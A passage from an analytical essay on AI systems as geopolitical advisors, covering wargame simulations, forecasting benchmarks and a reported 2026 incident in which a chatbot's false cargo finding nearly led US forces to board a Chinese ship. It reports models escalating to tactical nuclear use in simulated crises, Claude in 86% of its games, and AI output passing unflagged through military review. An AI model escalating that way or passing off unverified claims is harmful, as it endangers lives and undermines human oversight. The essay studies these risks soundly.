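Two rivals that consulted the same model might therefore get different advice about the same crisis. American officials who used such a model to predict China's actions might also underestimate how far China would escalate. These models are now old, but officials could test any advisor the same way, by describing a crisis, swapping the names of the countries and checking whether the recommendation changed for no good reason.

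### What such games can show about advice to people

In the simulated crises, the models played the leaders instead of advising a person who made the decisions. A human leader can reject advice to escalate, as Kennedy did when his military chiefs urged him to bomb Cuba.

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. They would rather use AI to help human players, for instance by suggesting how an adversary might respond. League and Dawson think games between models are still worth studying because people and AI systems will probably make future decisions together.

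A government choosing an AI advisor can best use crisis games to learn the system's tendencies before a real crisis. The games can show whether it becomes more aggressive under a deadline or when its instructions change. Running the same model a thousand times measures these tendencies more precisely, but it does not show whether they are wise, and there are no past nuclear wars between states to compare them with.

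Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Such comparisons help a little, but to measure an advisor's effect, researchers would have to give similar groups of officials the same crisis with and without the advisor and compare their decisions.

### Forecasting against the best people

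Forecasting is easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores predictions by AI models and people once the outcomes are known. Lower scores are better, as in the earlier ceasefire example, but ForecastBench also adjusts them for question difficulty. Before that adjustment, answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. GPT-4, which OpenAI released two years earlier, scored 0.131. Extending the trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend has held, the best models should now be about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

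The questions also cover subjects such as economics, so the scores do not measure geopolitical skill alone. A good average can also hide failure on the events that matter most. If war breaks out in one month out of 100, a forecaster who puts its chance at zero every month gets an excellent average score of 0.01 but gives no warning of the war.

Leaders also need to know what would happen if they acted differently. The British inquiry into the Falklands war found that this can be impossible to judge even afterwards.

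Models can also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current case. League and Dawson ran a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier. A model that does this could score well on familiar questions but fail in an unprecedented crisis.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an AI error got past the people who were supposed to check it. While the United States was at war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the story public on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

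An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Because the format was familiar, commanders who received the report had little reason to suspect that its main claim came from a chatbot.

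The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Before they boarded, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the error and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". That may overstate it, since boarding a merchant ship could have caused only a diplomatic crisis. But Beijing would have had to decide whether the boarding was a mistake or a deliberate provocation, and even an excellent Chinese advisor would have had trouble guessing that the cause was one analyst's question to a chatbot.

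CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the American armed forces have no common rules for catching them. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that the Defense Department wants to give AI models to all three million of its military and civilian staff. If one in a million of them passed on a serious false report each day, there would be about three such reports a day.

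The officials who stopped the operation found this error by going back to the original evidence. Labels showing which claims came from AI, with links to that evidence, would have made the error much easier to catch.

### How far these failures apply to superhuman advisors

A superhuman advisor should make far fewer mistakes like the one about the ship, since even a good human expert would have checked the manifest before reporting nuclear components. The advisor should also notice when it is repeating history or treating a government's public threats as its real intentions.

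Rarer mistakes can still do as much damage if people stop looking for them. Suppose a military receives 1,000 AI-assisted reports a year. If ten contain a serious error and officials catch nine of those, one gets through. If a better system produces only one such report a year, but officials trust the system so much that they no longer check, one still gets through.

Better analysis would not fix Operation RYAN's main fault either, which was that Andropov had decided an attack was coming before he sent his officers to look for signs of it. An advisor could tell such a leader that his list of signs proved nothing, but the leader could order it to keep searching and read only the results.

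The simulated nuclear crises are weaker evidence about superhuman advisors, because it is unclear whether the models escalated because of poor judgement. They may have played sensibly in a game that rewarded escalation, and a more capable model with the same goals might have played better without escalating less. Claude was the most accurate forecaster of the three models and won the most games, partly by working out which rivals it could pressure. It also crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 86% of its games, more often than either of the others.
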